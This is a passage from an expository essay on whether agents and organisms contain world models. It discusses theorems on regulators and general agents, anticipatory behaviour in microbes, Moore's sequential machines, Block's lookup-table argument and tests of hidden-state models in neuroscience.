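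Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat reads the temperature after each change and switches the heater off at 24 and on at 20. Once this cycle is under way, the room is between 20 and 23 degrees at the start of each minute with the heater on, and between 21 and 24 at the start of each minute with it off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the temperature is in the first range when the heater is on and in the second when it is off.

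These beliefs also change as they should. If the thermostat is on and reads 24, it switches off, and 24 is within the range for "off". If it reads 22, it stays on, and its belief is still "20 to 23", even though a reasoner could tell from the reading that the room is at exactly 22. Virgo and colleagues allow this because they let a reasoner forget information, as long as its belief still includes the true state. They prove that the system never leaves a group of combined states if and only if the beliefs read off from that group update consistently in this sense.

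The interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has one state and does nothing, but it regulates a door successfully. Under the theorem, an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the states in which the doorstop works. This belief never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which would change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem gives no reason to design every regulator by building a model first.

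This reconciles Brooks with Conant and Ashby by weakening what "having a model" means. The observer chooses what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how to interpret its states, and several interpretations may fit. Virgo and colleagues still think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that the models in Wonham's principle are a special case of this kind of belief updating. The useful question is then how much an agent's ascribed beliefs depend on its internal state, and the doorstop's don't depend on it at all.

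### What either-or choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees the state, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every goal up to a given depth, an agent with a failure rate of δ has at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance of success.

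Suppose a robot works a press that produces a good part with probability 0.7 on each pull of its lever. The robot can push a red button and then try to make at most r good parts in 25 pulls, or push a green button and then try to make more than r. If r is 10, a robot that knows the press will push green, because it will almost certainly make more than 10 good parts. If r is 20, it will push red. The best choice changes from green to red at r = 18, since the chance of making at most 17 good parts is 0.49 and the chance of making at most 18 is 0.66. An examiner who asks about every value of r can therefore infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might already switch at 17, where the two options are almost equally good, so its choices reveal the probability a little less precisely.

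Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P. For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the examiner can be sure only that the probability is between about 0.4 and 0.6. Depth 51 allows for 25 pulls, because each pull takes two sub-goals (reaching the lever and pulling it, then getting the specified result) and the choice of button takes one more. The fraction of successes in 25 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the failure rate raises this to 0.105. Reducing the error tenfold would require goals about a hundred times as deep.

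Even an agent that usually fails can reveal a lot about its environment if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is again 0.105 at a depth of 451. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 and failure rate 0.1 is 0.021, about twice that probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

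Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

### Why agents with immediate goals escape

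The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose the robot has two levers and its only goal is to get a good part on the next pull. It has to identify the better lever, but it doesn't need to estimate how often either one works. It would choose the same lever whether the two worked 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

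Goals about repeated attempts are different because they compare a probability with a number, such as 18 out of 25. The flood example is similar, with the cargo's fee as the number. In both cases, the agent has to distinguish between probabilities because the possible tasks vary. Brooks's robots could do without a model partly because they faced a narrow range of immediate tasks. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to agents that can handle many long tasks, and their theorem supports this if "model" means information that someone could extract from the agent's choices.

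### Random choices, hidden states and partial competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would achieve these goals at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 instead of 0.105 for the same probability of 0.5, depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1.

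Cifuentes also proves that simpler goals are enough. The examiner can ask the robot to choose between making r good parts in a row and making s bad parts in a row. If a robot that always chooses the likelier option prefers one good part to two bad ones in a row, the examiner can infer that the press works at least 38% of the time, because p is greater than (1 − p)² only above that value.

More surprisingly, the result still holds if the agent can't see the state, even if all states look the same to it. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually pull the lever 25 times, even if it can't tell when it does. Its only real decision is which button to push at the start, and for that it needs to know the odds. The result depends on defining the goals by the true states, so that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent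 observes, it could act optimally without knowing the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent is competent enough for the original theorem. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose choices are fixed by its goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, their bound is about 0.043, less than half the original. At this failure rate, their bound never falls below 0.031 at any depth, so the original bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530.

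The examiner needs the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, to decide which ones to certify. The procedure is therefore better suited to checking an agent than to learning about an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues tried it in a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. They had built their agents to plan from an explicit but incomplete model, so the experiment tests whether the method finds the accurate parts of that model. It doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model has learned one anyway.

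They also prove that behaviour alone can't identify the true environment if the agent performs badly on the goals in question, because the same behaviour would be good enough in some other environment. For example, a robot that keeps choosing the worse lever would look competent in a world where that lever is better. We can't tell from its choices whether it has a wrong belief about the levers or plans badly with a correct one. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own beliefs instead of the facts, but only by assuming that it has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it.

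### Does recoverable mean contained?

Suppose the robot's designer works out the answers about the press in advance and stores them in a table, with green for every r up to 17 and red from 18 onwards. An examiner could recover the probability of a good part from the robot's choices to within a few hundredths. But no part of the robot represents that probability, and the robot couldn't use the table to estimate how many pulls it would take to make 100 good parts. The table contains information about the press and guides what the robot does, whereas a trace of an ancient sea in a camel's DNA doesn't guide what the camel does. The table still isn't a model in the sense used here, because its entries don't correspond to the states of the press and the changes between them.

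Being able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the agent contains one in that sense. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. However, a table becomes impractical as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of reasonable size that could handle most of them would have to work out its answers from something much more compact. A set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. Like Wentworth's, this argument assumes limited memory, which the theorem about general agents does not. To find out how a particular agent chooses its actions, researchers would have to alter its internal state, as the zoologist would with the gull's brain.

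Even an agent that stores every transition probability may not understand its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that when two parts of the environment change in the same step, one usually can't tell from these probabilities which part affects the other. A robot might know exactly how a boiler's pressure gauge and warning lamp change together, and pursue any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the gauge controls the lamp. If an engineer disconnected the gauge, the robot couldn't tell whether the lamp would still come on. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

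## How organisms anticipate things more complex than themselves

The theorems about control concern idealised agents, but most organisms are far from optimal and many have no brain. A bacterium is much simpler than the gut it lives in, yet some bacteria prepare for upcoming changes there.

Changes that come at regular intervals are the easiest to anticipate. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have a chemical clock that cycles about once a day. Oxygen from photosynthesis interferes with the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into nutrients. Some species therefore photosynthesise by day and step up the enzyme's activity just before dark, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*. The clock's states change in step with the day, so it is a model in the sense used here, but only of the time of day. It does the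 same job as the oscillating component that an autopilot needs to counter a tide.

### Warmth as a warning of oxygen loss

Other changes come at irregular times but in a regular order. When an animal swallows the bacterium *E. coli*, the bacterium warms to 37°C at once and loses oxygen later, on its way into the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested whether it responds to warmth as an early warning of oxygen loss. They grew *E. coli* in tanks where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured changes in gene activity. Warming the bacteria from 25°C to 37°C had effects similar to those of removing oxygen. The changes caused by removing oxygen had a correlation of 0.39 with those caused by warming, compared with 0.11 for osmotic stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light. The warmed bacteria turned down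 their genes for respiring with oxygen even though they still had plenty of it, a response that suits a bacterium on its way into a gut but not the conditions in the tank.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the two responses overlap because of an unavoidable chemical connection between heat and respiration. They grew bacteria in an environment where oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling, the opposite of what happens in an animal. In fewer than 100 generations, the bacteria's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50% and the link between the two responses weakened. Their correlation was 0.19 sixteen minutes after warming, compared with 0.53 in the parent strain, and 0.06 after 44 minutes, compared with 0.39.

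So chemistry doesn't force the two responses to occur together. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the link evolved. Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature of the bacterium's natural surroundings could have produced it. A harmless side effect would also disappear once it began to harm the bacterium. They also found that removing oxygen switched on genes that protect against heat. This response can't be a forecast, because the warmth comes before the drop in oxygen. They suggest that the bacterium also uses the two signals together to confirm where it is.

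They also evolved simulated cells, whose workings are easier to trace. In one simulation, food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not when both came together. The fittest cell evolved a network with 31 connections, 11 of them essential. When the first signal came on, the cell made a protein that started production of its food-harvesting protein but blocked the last step. When the signal ended, the blocking protein quickly broke down, so the harvesting protein was ready when the food came. The time the blocking protein lasted therefore corresponded to the delay between signal and food.

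### Sugars that arrive in order

*E. coli* also meets sugars in a regular order. Lactose is plentiful in the first part of the small intestine and maltose in the last part, which the bacterium reaches about three hours later, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that bacteria exposed to lactose first did better on maltose. Steinberg (2012), in *Bet-hedging in the evolutionarily-conditioned response of Escherichia coli towards sugars*, a thesis from the same laboratory, explains that lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on the lactose genes. Yeast showed a similar pattern. Heat or alcohol, which come early in winemaking, helped it survive the oxidative stress that comes later. Exposure in the reverse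 order didn't protect it, whereas a general stress response would probably have worked in both directions.

Mitchell and colleagues compared this with Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at the sound of a bell and stopped when food no longer followed it. To test the comparison, they used bacteria that had lived on lactose without maltose. *Bacteria can plan ahead* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2009) reports that after several months, lactose no longer switched on the bacteria's maltose genes, but maltose still did.

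A simple calculation shows why selection would remove the link. Suppose that preparing for maltose always reduces a bacterium's growth by 2% but adds 10% if maltose comes. Preparing then increases growth on average if maltose follows lactose more than one time in five. If maltose never comes, preparing only slows growth. Steinberg found that the maltose genes responded much more unevenly from cell to cell to lactose than to maltose. This might be a form of hedging, with some cells preparing and others waiting.

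Later work suggests that these drawbacks matter. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, studied seven nutrients and found 67% of the anticipatory responses they expected from the nutrients' order in the gut. They had to estimate some concentrations from enzymes, so the expected order was uncertain. In one of the mismatches, galactose comes before maltose but turns the maltose genes down. Rai and colleagues made mutants in which galactose switched these genes on. These mutants were 12% to 20% less fit than the ordinary strain, even when maltose followed an hour later.

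In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) evolved a new anticipatory response in the laboratory. Every 12 hours, they switched three lines of *E. coli* between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a weedkiller that causes oxidative stress. They chose a poison as the second signal because their mathematical model predicted that anticipation would evolve more readily when being unprepared did more harm. After 300 generations, earlier exposure to rhamnose did not improve growth in paraquat. By 600 generations it helped two of the three lines, and by about 850 it helped all three. It never helped control lines that had evolved with only one of the chemicals.

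The growth results are noisy, and Mahilkar and colleagues marked some differences that chance alone could produce up to 15% of the time. The evidence from gene activity is clearer. In all three lines, but not in their ancestor, rhamnose switched on a gene that defends against oxidative stress. The lines shared mutations in a gene for using glycerol, but their other mutations differed, and several of those were in genes that influence many others. Different sets of mutations can apparently produce the same link between rhamnose and the defense gene.

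*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* gives reason to doubt Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that anticipation may be ubiquitous in biology. It reports a search of 203 pairs of conditions in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, that found only two statistically significant cases of possible anticipation. In the stronger case, bacteria growing on amino acids switched on genes useful for growing on gelatin, probably because they couldn't distinguish amino acids from the short amino acid chains in gelatin. However, the search covered all pairs of conditions with enough data, not just those that follow each other in nature, so it may understate how common anticipation is where one condition reliably follows another.

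### A slime mould that keeps time

These bacteria acquired the information through selection over many generations. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a huge single cell that crawls about a centimetre an hour, seems to learn a rhythm within a few hours.

Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let pieces of slime mould crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air. They then exposed them to three ten-minute pulses of cooler, drier air, usually an hour apart. The slime moulds slowed down during each pulse. The air then stayed warm and humid, but many slowed down again when the next pulse was due. Average speed across 43 tests fell at that moment, compared with the average across 39 controls that had not had the earlier pulses. In a larger set of 121 tests with hourly pulses, 60% slowed on time at least once, 30% at least twice and 10% three times.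 Intervals from 30 to 90 minutes gave roughly similar results.

After the rhythm faded, a single new pulse could bring it back. Between 33% and 63% of the slime moulds slowed an hour after the pulse, depending on when it came. Saigusa and colleagues doubt that this apparent recall is real, because it worked only with the hourly rhythm and not with intervals of 40 or 80 minutes.

One possible explanation for this behaviour is that the cell contains many chemical cycles with different periods. In this model, the cycles start out of step, so their effects on the cell's speed cancel out. Repeated pulses bring the cycles with periods of about an hour into step, and these then slow the cell down every hour until they drift apart. Cycles with exactly the same period stay in step with one another, so after the groups with slightly different periods have drifted apart, one more pulse can line them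 up again.

Pulses this far apart are rare in nature, so selection probably didn't build in any particular rhythm. It seems to have produced a mechanism that can pick up many rhythms, including ones the slime mould's ancestors never met. But the mechanism captures only the period and timing of the pulses. If the pulses stop, the slime mould still slows down when the next one is due.

Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, ran a similar test on 21 cells of another species, using four pulses of blue light. When the first missed pulse was due, the flow inside the cells was about 30% slower than just before, but it didn't slow significantly at the second or third. They also report that six cells slowed at all three, which they take to mean that nearly a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes. But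 they counted any brief drop of more than 20% as slowing, and 8 of the 21 cells had such a drop in one of the two periods measured before the first pulse. The people measuring the flow also knew which part of the recording they were looking at. The result at the first missed pulse supports anticipation in a second species, but the evidence that it lasts beyond that pulse is weak.

### How a bacterium follows a gradient

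*E. coli* finds food without a map. It swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises along its path, it tumbles less often, so runs towards the source last longer.

To do this, the bacterium has to respond to changes in a chemical's concentration and ignore the background level. When someone adds the chemical evenly, the bacteria tumble less at first, then return to their original rate, as *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) explains. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes measurements in living cells in which the internal signal also returned almost to its starting level while the chemical was still present.

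The bacterium achieves this by integral feedback, the same method as the ferry autopilot's running total. Enzymes add or remove small chemical tags on its receptors until the signal that triggers tumbling returns to normal. In a simplified version, let c be the concentration, m the number of tags, a the signal and a₀ its normal level, with all quantities in suitable units. Then

a = m − c, and m changes at the rate k(a₀ − a),

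where k is a constant. If c stays the same, m settles at a₀ + c and the signal returns to a₀. If c rises steadily at a rate r, m must rise equally fast, which happens only when a = a₀ − r/k. The signal then stays below normal, and the bacterium tumbles less, for as long as the concentration keeps rising. An autopilot with only a running total would make the same kind of error if the current kept getting stronger. For the ferry this is a fault, but it is what lets the bacterium follow a gradient. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) cites earlier work showing that following gradients in this way necessarily requires integral feedback.

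This is a borderline case of modelling. The tags record the recent background concentration, so a chemist could estimate it by counting them. But the mechanism reproduces only the simplest pattern, a constant concentration. Nothing in it corresponds to where the food is or how it spreads, and a useless chemical that acted on the receptors in the same way would attract the bacterium just as well.

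### Catching a ball without calculating its path

Dawkins wrote that a person catching a high ball "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations", and that something equivalent to solving them happens subconsciously. *Embodied Heuristics* contrasts this with the idea that the catcher follows a simple rule. The best-known rule, Chapman's, is to run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

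To see why it works, ignore air resistance and the catcher's height. Suppose the ball stays in the air for a time T and moves forward at a speed v. After a time t, its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it is still v(T − t) from its landing point. For someone standing there, the slope of the line of sight to the ball is

height ÷ distance = gt/(2v),

which rises at a constant rate. Take a ball that flies for 4 seconds at 20 metres per second, with g rounded to 10. From the landing point, the slope is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 after one, two and three seconds. From 10 metres too far back, it is 0.21, 0.40 and 0.50, so the ball's rise slows down and the catcher should run forward. From 10 metres too close, it is 0.30, 0.67 and 1.50, so the catcher should run back.

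The catcher doesn't need to know g, v or T, and the rule would work equally well on the Moon. A rival rule is to run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. *No free lunch in ball catching* reports support for this rule from studies of people catching balls and of Frisbee catching, including by dogs, but researchers still disagree about which account best fits human behaviour. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that with either rule, the catcher only has to adjust to the ball's current motion and needn't predict where it will land.

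Catchers may still predict, though. *The predictive outfielder* argues that these rules leave out the prediction needed to compensate for delays in planning movements. Dogs can also anticipate where a Frisbee is going. In *Dogs accurately track a moving object on a screen*, Völter, Karl and Huber (2020) showed 14 pet dogs a video of two people throwing a Frisbee back and forth. As the video went on, the dogs began to look at the catcher before the Frisbee arrived. It is unclear whether dogs use this ability when they run after one.

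The rule captures how the ball's apparent motion depends on where the catcher stands. The catcher watches the real ball instead of modeling its flight, an approach Brooks recommended for robots. The rule therefore fails if the catcher loses sight of the ball, whereas someone who had predicted the landing point could still run there.

### Exploiting a more complex animal

A simple organism can also use a complex one without modelling how it works. According to *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps*, a female thynnine wasp mates by climbing onto a low plant and releasing a scent, and a male then carries her off. Australian hammer orchids have a hinged petal that looks and smells like a female wasp. When a male tries to fly away with it, the hinge swings him against the part of the flower that holds the pollen.

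The orchid has captured one fact about the wasp, that the orchid's scent makes males of that species try to mate. The wasp's brain and muscles do the complicated work of searching, steering and grasping. The scent can be simple. In another group of Australian orchids, each species attracts its wasps with one or two compounds, according to *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida*.

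Selection could also start from scents that orchids already had. European *Ophrys* orchids often rely on alkenes, a family of hydrocarbons, to attract male bees. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found alkenes in 18 of the 20 related species they examined, and concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* were already making them before the deception evolved. Plants whose mixture happened to attract more males would have left more offspring. *Advances and prospects of orchid research and industrialization* reports that researchers have since found a gene responsible for differences in these compounds between *Ophrys* species, so part of the link between scent and bee is stored in that gene.

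Orchids of this kind often have only one pollinator species. If the females of that species changed their scent, the flowers would stop attracting males, and an individual plant couldn't work out a new scent. By contrast, an ape that predicts a person's actions may be able to adjust when the person behaves differently.

Parasites can exploit their hosts in a similar way. The lancet liver fluke has to get from an ant into a grazing animal such as a sheep. One larva settles in the ant's brain, and when the air cools in the evening, the ant climbs a blade of grass and grips it with its jaws until the air warms. The ant does the climbing and gripping, so the fluke needs no model of the ant's nervous system or of sheep. Its lineage has captured the fact that a larva there makes the ant behave in a way that often gets the ant eaten. In a meadow without grazing animals, the ant still climbs, but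 the fluke can't reach its next host.

*Toxoplasma*, a parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats, can make infected rodents less afraid of them. Experimental results conflict on whether the rodents lose their fear of cats in particular or become bolder in general. If they become bolder in general, the link that *Toxoplasma* exploits isn't specific to cats.

### Competence without comprehension

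The philosopher Daniel Dennett called abilities like these "competence without comprehension". He compared a termite mound with a church by the architect Antoni Gaudí. The two can look alike, but Gaudí had plans and reasons, while no termite has a plan of the mound. The mound's features still have reasons, because they helped earlier termites survive. Similarly, there is a good reason for *E. coli* to stop respiring with oxygen when it warms up, but nothing in the bacterium has to represent that reason.

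Neither the bacterium nor its lineage understands the gut in the sense used here, which requires being able to deal with changed conditions. The bacterium responds to warmth in the same way in an oxygen-rich laboratory tank as in an animal's mouth. Its lineage did adapt when Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed the usual order, but only because bacteria with the old response grew more slowly after the change. Nothing in the lineage could work out beforehand, as the researchers could, that the old response would be harmful.

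By Freeborn's weaker definition, however, *E. coli* may understand a little, since it contains a structure that tracks a real regularity and supports useful predictions. *The cognitive cell* treats this kind of prediction as part of bacterial cognition. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* argues that learning by association requires a mechanism for encoding mutual information. The slime mould seems to have such a mechanism, because each individual learns the rhythm it experiences. An individual *E. coli* inherits the link between warmth and oxygen loss rather than learning it.

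Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences. If so, there may be no sharp point at which a collection of links becomes understanding. We can still compare organisms by how many changes they can handle without further evolution or training. The link between lactose and maltose fails as soon as maltose stops following lactose. The ball-catching rule works for different speeds, light winds and even different gravity, but someone with only that rule couldn't say where the ball would land if nobody caught it.

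## Why predicting behaviour does not settle internal states

Two fielders can make the same catches even if one follows a rule about the ball's apparent motion and the other predicts where it will land. Someone who can predict where they will run may still not know which fielder uses which method. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem for machines with a finite number of internal states. In these machines, the present state determines the output, and the present state and the input together determine the next state. Moore proved that whatever finite set of input sequences an experimenter tries on such a machine, some other machine would have given exactly the same outputs, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

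### A lamp and a hidden drum

A sealed box has a button and a lamp. Each press turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. The box might contain a switch with two positions, or a drum that makes a quarter-turn at each press and has electrical contacts at two opposite positions. The drum has four states, two more than this behaviour requires, but no sequence of presses can distinguish it from the switch.

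The box might also contain a counter that copies the switch for a thousand presses and then leaves the lamp off for good. Press 1,001 would reveal the counter, but a tester who stopped at 1,000 could not rule it out. Moore's theorem depends on machines like this. A longer test can rule out any particular machine, but there is always another that would deviate later.

Even so, we can define what the switch and the drum have in common. The procedure for finding causal states also works on a machine's own states. We group them by whether the lamp is on, then split any group whose members would respond differently to further presses. The drum's two "off" positions stay in the same group, because each leads to "on", then "off", alternating forever. Merging the states in each final group gives the *minimal machine*, which in this case is the two-position switch. Moore showed that if no test can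 tell two machines apart, and each can get from any of its states to any other, they have the same minimal machine, apart from the names of its states.

To find the minimal machine from outside, a tester needs to know an upper limit on the number of states. If two machines have at most n states each, any difference in how they respond from their starting states will appear within 2n − 2 presses. A tester who knows that a two-button box has at most four states would therefore have to try all 64 sequences of six presses, resetting the box to the same starting state before each one.

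An experiment must also reach the states in question. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) studied linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. They proved that an experiment's starting state and inputs limit what anyone can learn from it about the system. The experiment still uniquely determines the dynamics of the part it reaches, so an experimenter who can't identify the whole system may learn exactly how that part works.

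A hidden structure is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the available observations, up to relabelling. If the tester knows the box has at most four states, the lamp's minimal machine is identifiable but the contents of the box are not, because the box could hold a larger machine that behaves the same way. Engineers and natural selection don't always produce the smallest machine that will do a job.

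Opening the box would show whether it contains a drum. If it contained both a drum and a switch, an inspector could find out which one controls the lamp by bending away one of the drum's contacts. If the drum does, the lamp will now light once in every four presses instead of twice, and if the switch does, nothing will change. Pressing the button without opening the box could not provide this evidence. An examiner who recovers a world model from an agent's choices is in the same position as someone who has only pressed the button, because both have observed only behaviour. Researchers who find a map or a physical law inside a trained network have looked inside, but they still have to alter it to show that the network uses it.

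### A table of every conversation

As an extreme case, the philosopher Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

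Block imagined a machine that would reply sensibly to anything. He thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, but he didn't require that process to be human. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as people do but had very different psychological mechanisms.

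The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block himself estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn, even if each is under 500 characters and consists mostly of common words. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle. A table covering 50 exchanges would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

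Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. A definition fails if there is even a logically possible counterexample, so it doesn't matter whether the machine could actually exist. McDermott quotes a response from the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They argue that Alan Turing, who proposed judging machines by conversation, wasn't offering a definition. In their view, he claimed only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking, so a machine that couldn't actually exist is not a counterexample.

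Both replies seem right, because they concern different claims. The table shows that outputs alone don't logically determine what is inside a system, but we can conclude little from it about real predictors, because their size is further evidence. A head-sized device that replied as well couldn't contain the table. Like an agent with a vast range of goals, it would need something more compact. That still leaves many possibilities for what is inside. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. The computer would model the person in great detail, but Block doubts that it would be doing philosophy when the person was.

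McDermott also doubts that the table would necessarily lack intelligence. Suppose an automatic procedure worked out all of an intelligent program's possible replies in advance and stored them. If the original program had mental states, McDermott argues, we can't assume that the stored version has none. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for another reason, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner processing, shows that it isn't intelligent.

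### Brain models with states that the brain may lack

Neuroscientists face a version of the drum problem when they record neurons. They often fit models in which a few hidden variables drive all the recorded activity, and test them by *co-smoothing*, where the model has to predict the activity of some withheld neurons from the rest. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, examined whether a good score means that the model has found the right hidden states.

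One study simulated a "teacher" that cycled through four hidden states in a nearly fixed order. In each state, each simulated neuron had its own probability of firing. The study then trained 400 "student" models, with between 4 and 15 states, on the teacher's output. All the students predicted the concealed neurons well, and their states could be used to work out the teacher's state with little error. But the teacher's state often could not be used to work out a student's state, because many students had states and transitions that corresponded to nothing in the teacher.

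One student with ten states mostly kept to a four-state cycle like the teacher's and rarely used the other six. Another, with eight states, also contained the cycle but had an extra branch leading into it and sometimes left it. Its extra states gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as the real states, so they didn't make its predictions worse and, like the drum's extra positions, could not be detected from outside.

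Dabholkar and Barak propose a test called few-shot co-smoothing to detect this. It keeps the student's hidden states fixed and uses them to predict the activity of a new set of neurons, fitting the connection between the two on only a few trials. Extra states make the prediction worse because each state gets a smaller share of the data.

Suppose a new neuron fires with probability 0.3 at each of two moments in each of six trials. A student that treats the two moments alike estimates this probability from 12 observations, with a standard error of 0.13. A student that uses a different state for each moment has only six observations per estimate, and a standard error of 0.19. With thousands of trials, both would estimate the probability accurately.

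In the simulations, the test used six trials, and among students with nearly perfect ordinary scores, those with more extra dynamics did worse on it. Dabholkar and Barak then used recordings from monkeys performing a maze task, where nobody knows the true hidden states. They trained many models of two kinds and tried to work out each model's states from those of every other model. They reasoned that good models should all share the real dynamics but mostly have different extras, so the best model would be the one whose states were easiest to work out from the others. Few-shot scores, now based on 128 trials, tended to agree with this ranking, but ordinary scores did not.

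The evidence from monkeys is limited to one dataset, and Dabholkar and Barak chose the number of trials and a fitting parameter so that the scores would separate the models. If all the models had the same spurious feature, comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The test also favours models without redundant states, so in the lamp example it would favour the two-position switch even if the box contained the drum. Researchers can use the test to spot structure that the data don't support, but not to prove that the brain lacks that structure.

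### Right states, wrong changes

A model can also have hidden states that match the real ones but change in the wrong way. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) studied simulated nerve cells that obey the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Three hidden variables, called gates, control how easily sodium and potassium currents flow through the cell's membrane. Zang and colleagues trained models on only current and voltage, then fitted a simple decoder to estimate the gates from each model's hidden state and the voltage.

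For models with three hidden dimensions, the decoder accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the gates under familiar kinds of stimulation, but only 38% under new kinds. With six dimensions, it accounted for 84% under new kinds. Good decoding in one setting was therefore poor evidence that the decoder would work in another.

Zang and colleagues also looked at experiments in which the researcher controls the voltage. In these, the decoder accounted for over 99% of the variation in one fast-changing gate, but the voltage alone accounted for 97.6%, so the hidden state added little. The rate of change calculated from the decoded gate also disagreed with the true equations.

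A small error in a fast variable can mean a large error in its rate of change. If a gate moves towards its resting value with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its value contributes an error of 0.1 per millisecond to its rate. Another error may cancel this or make it worse. This is one reason researchers need to test the states and their changes separately.

### What stimulation can add

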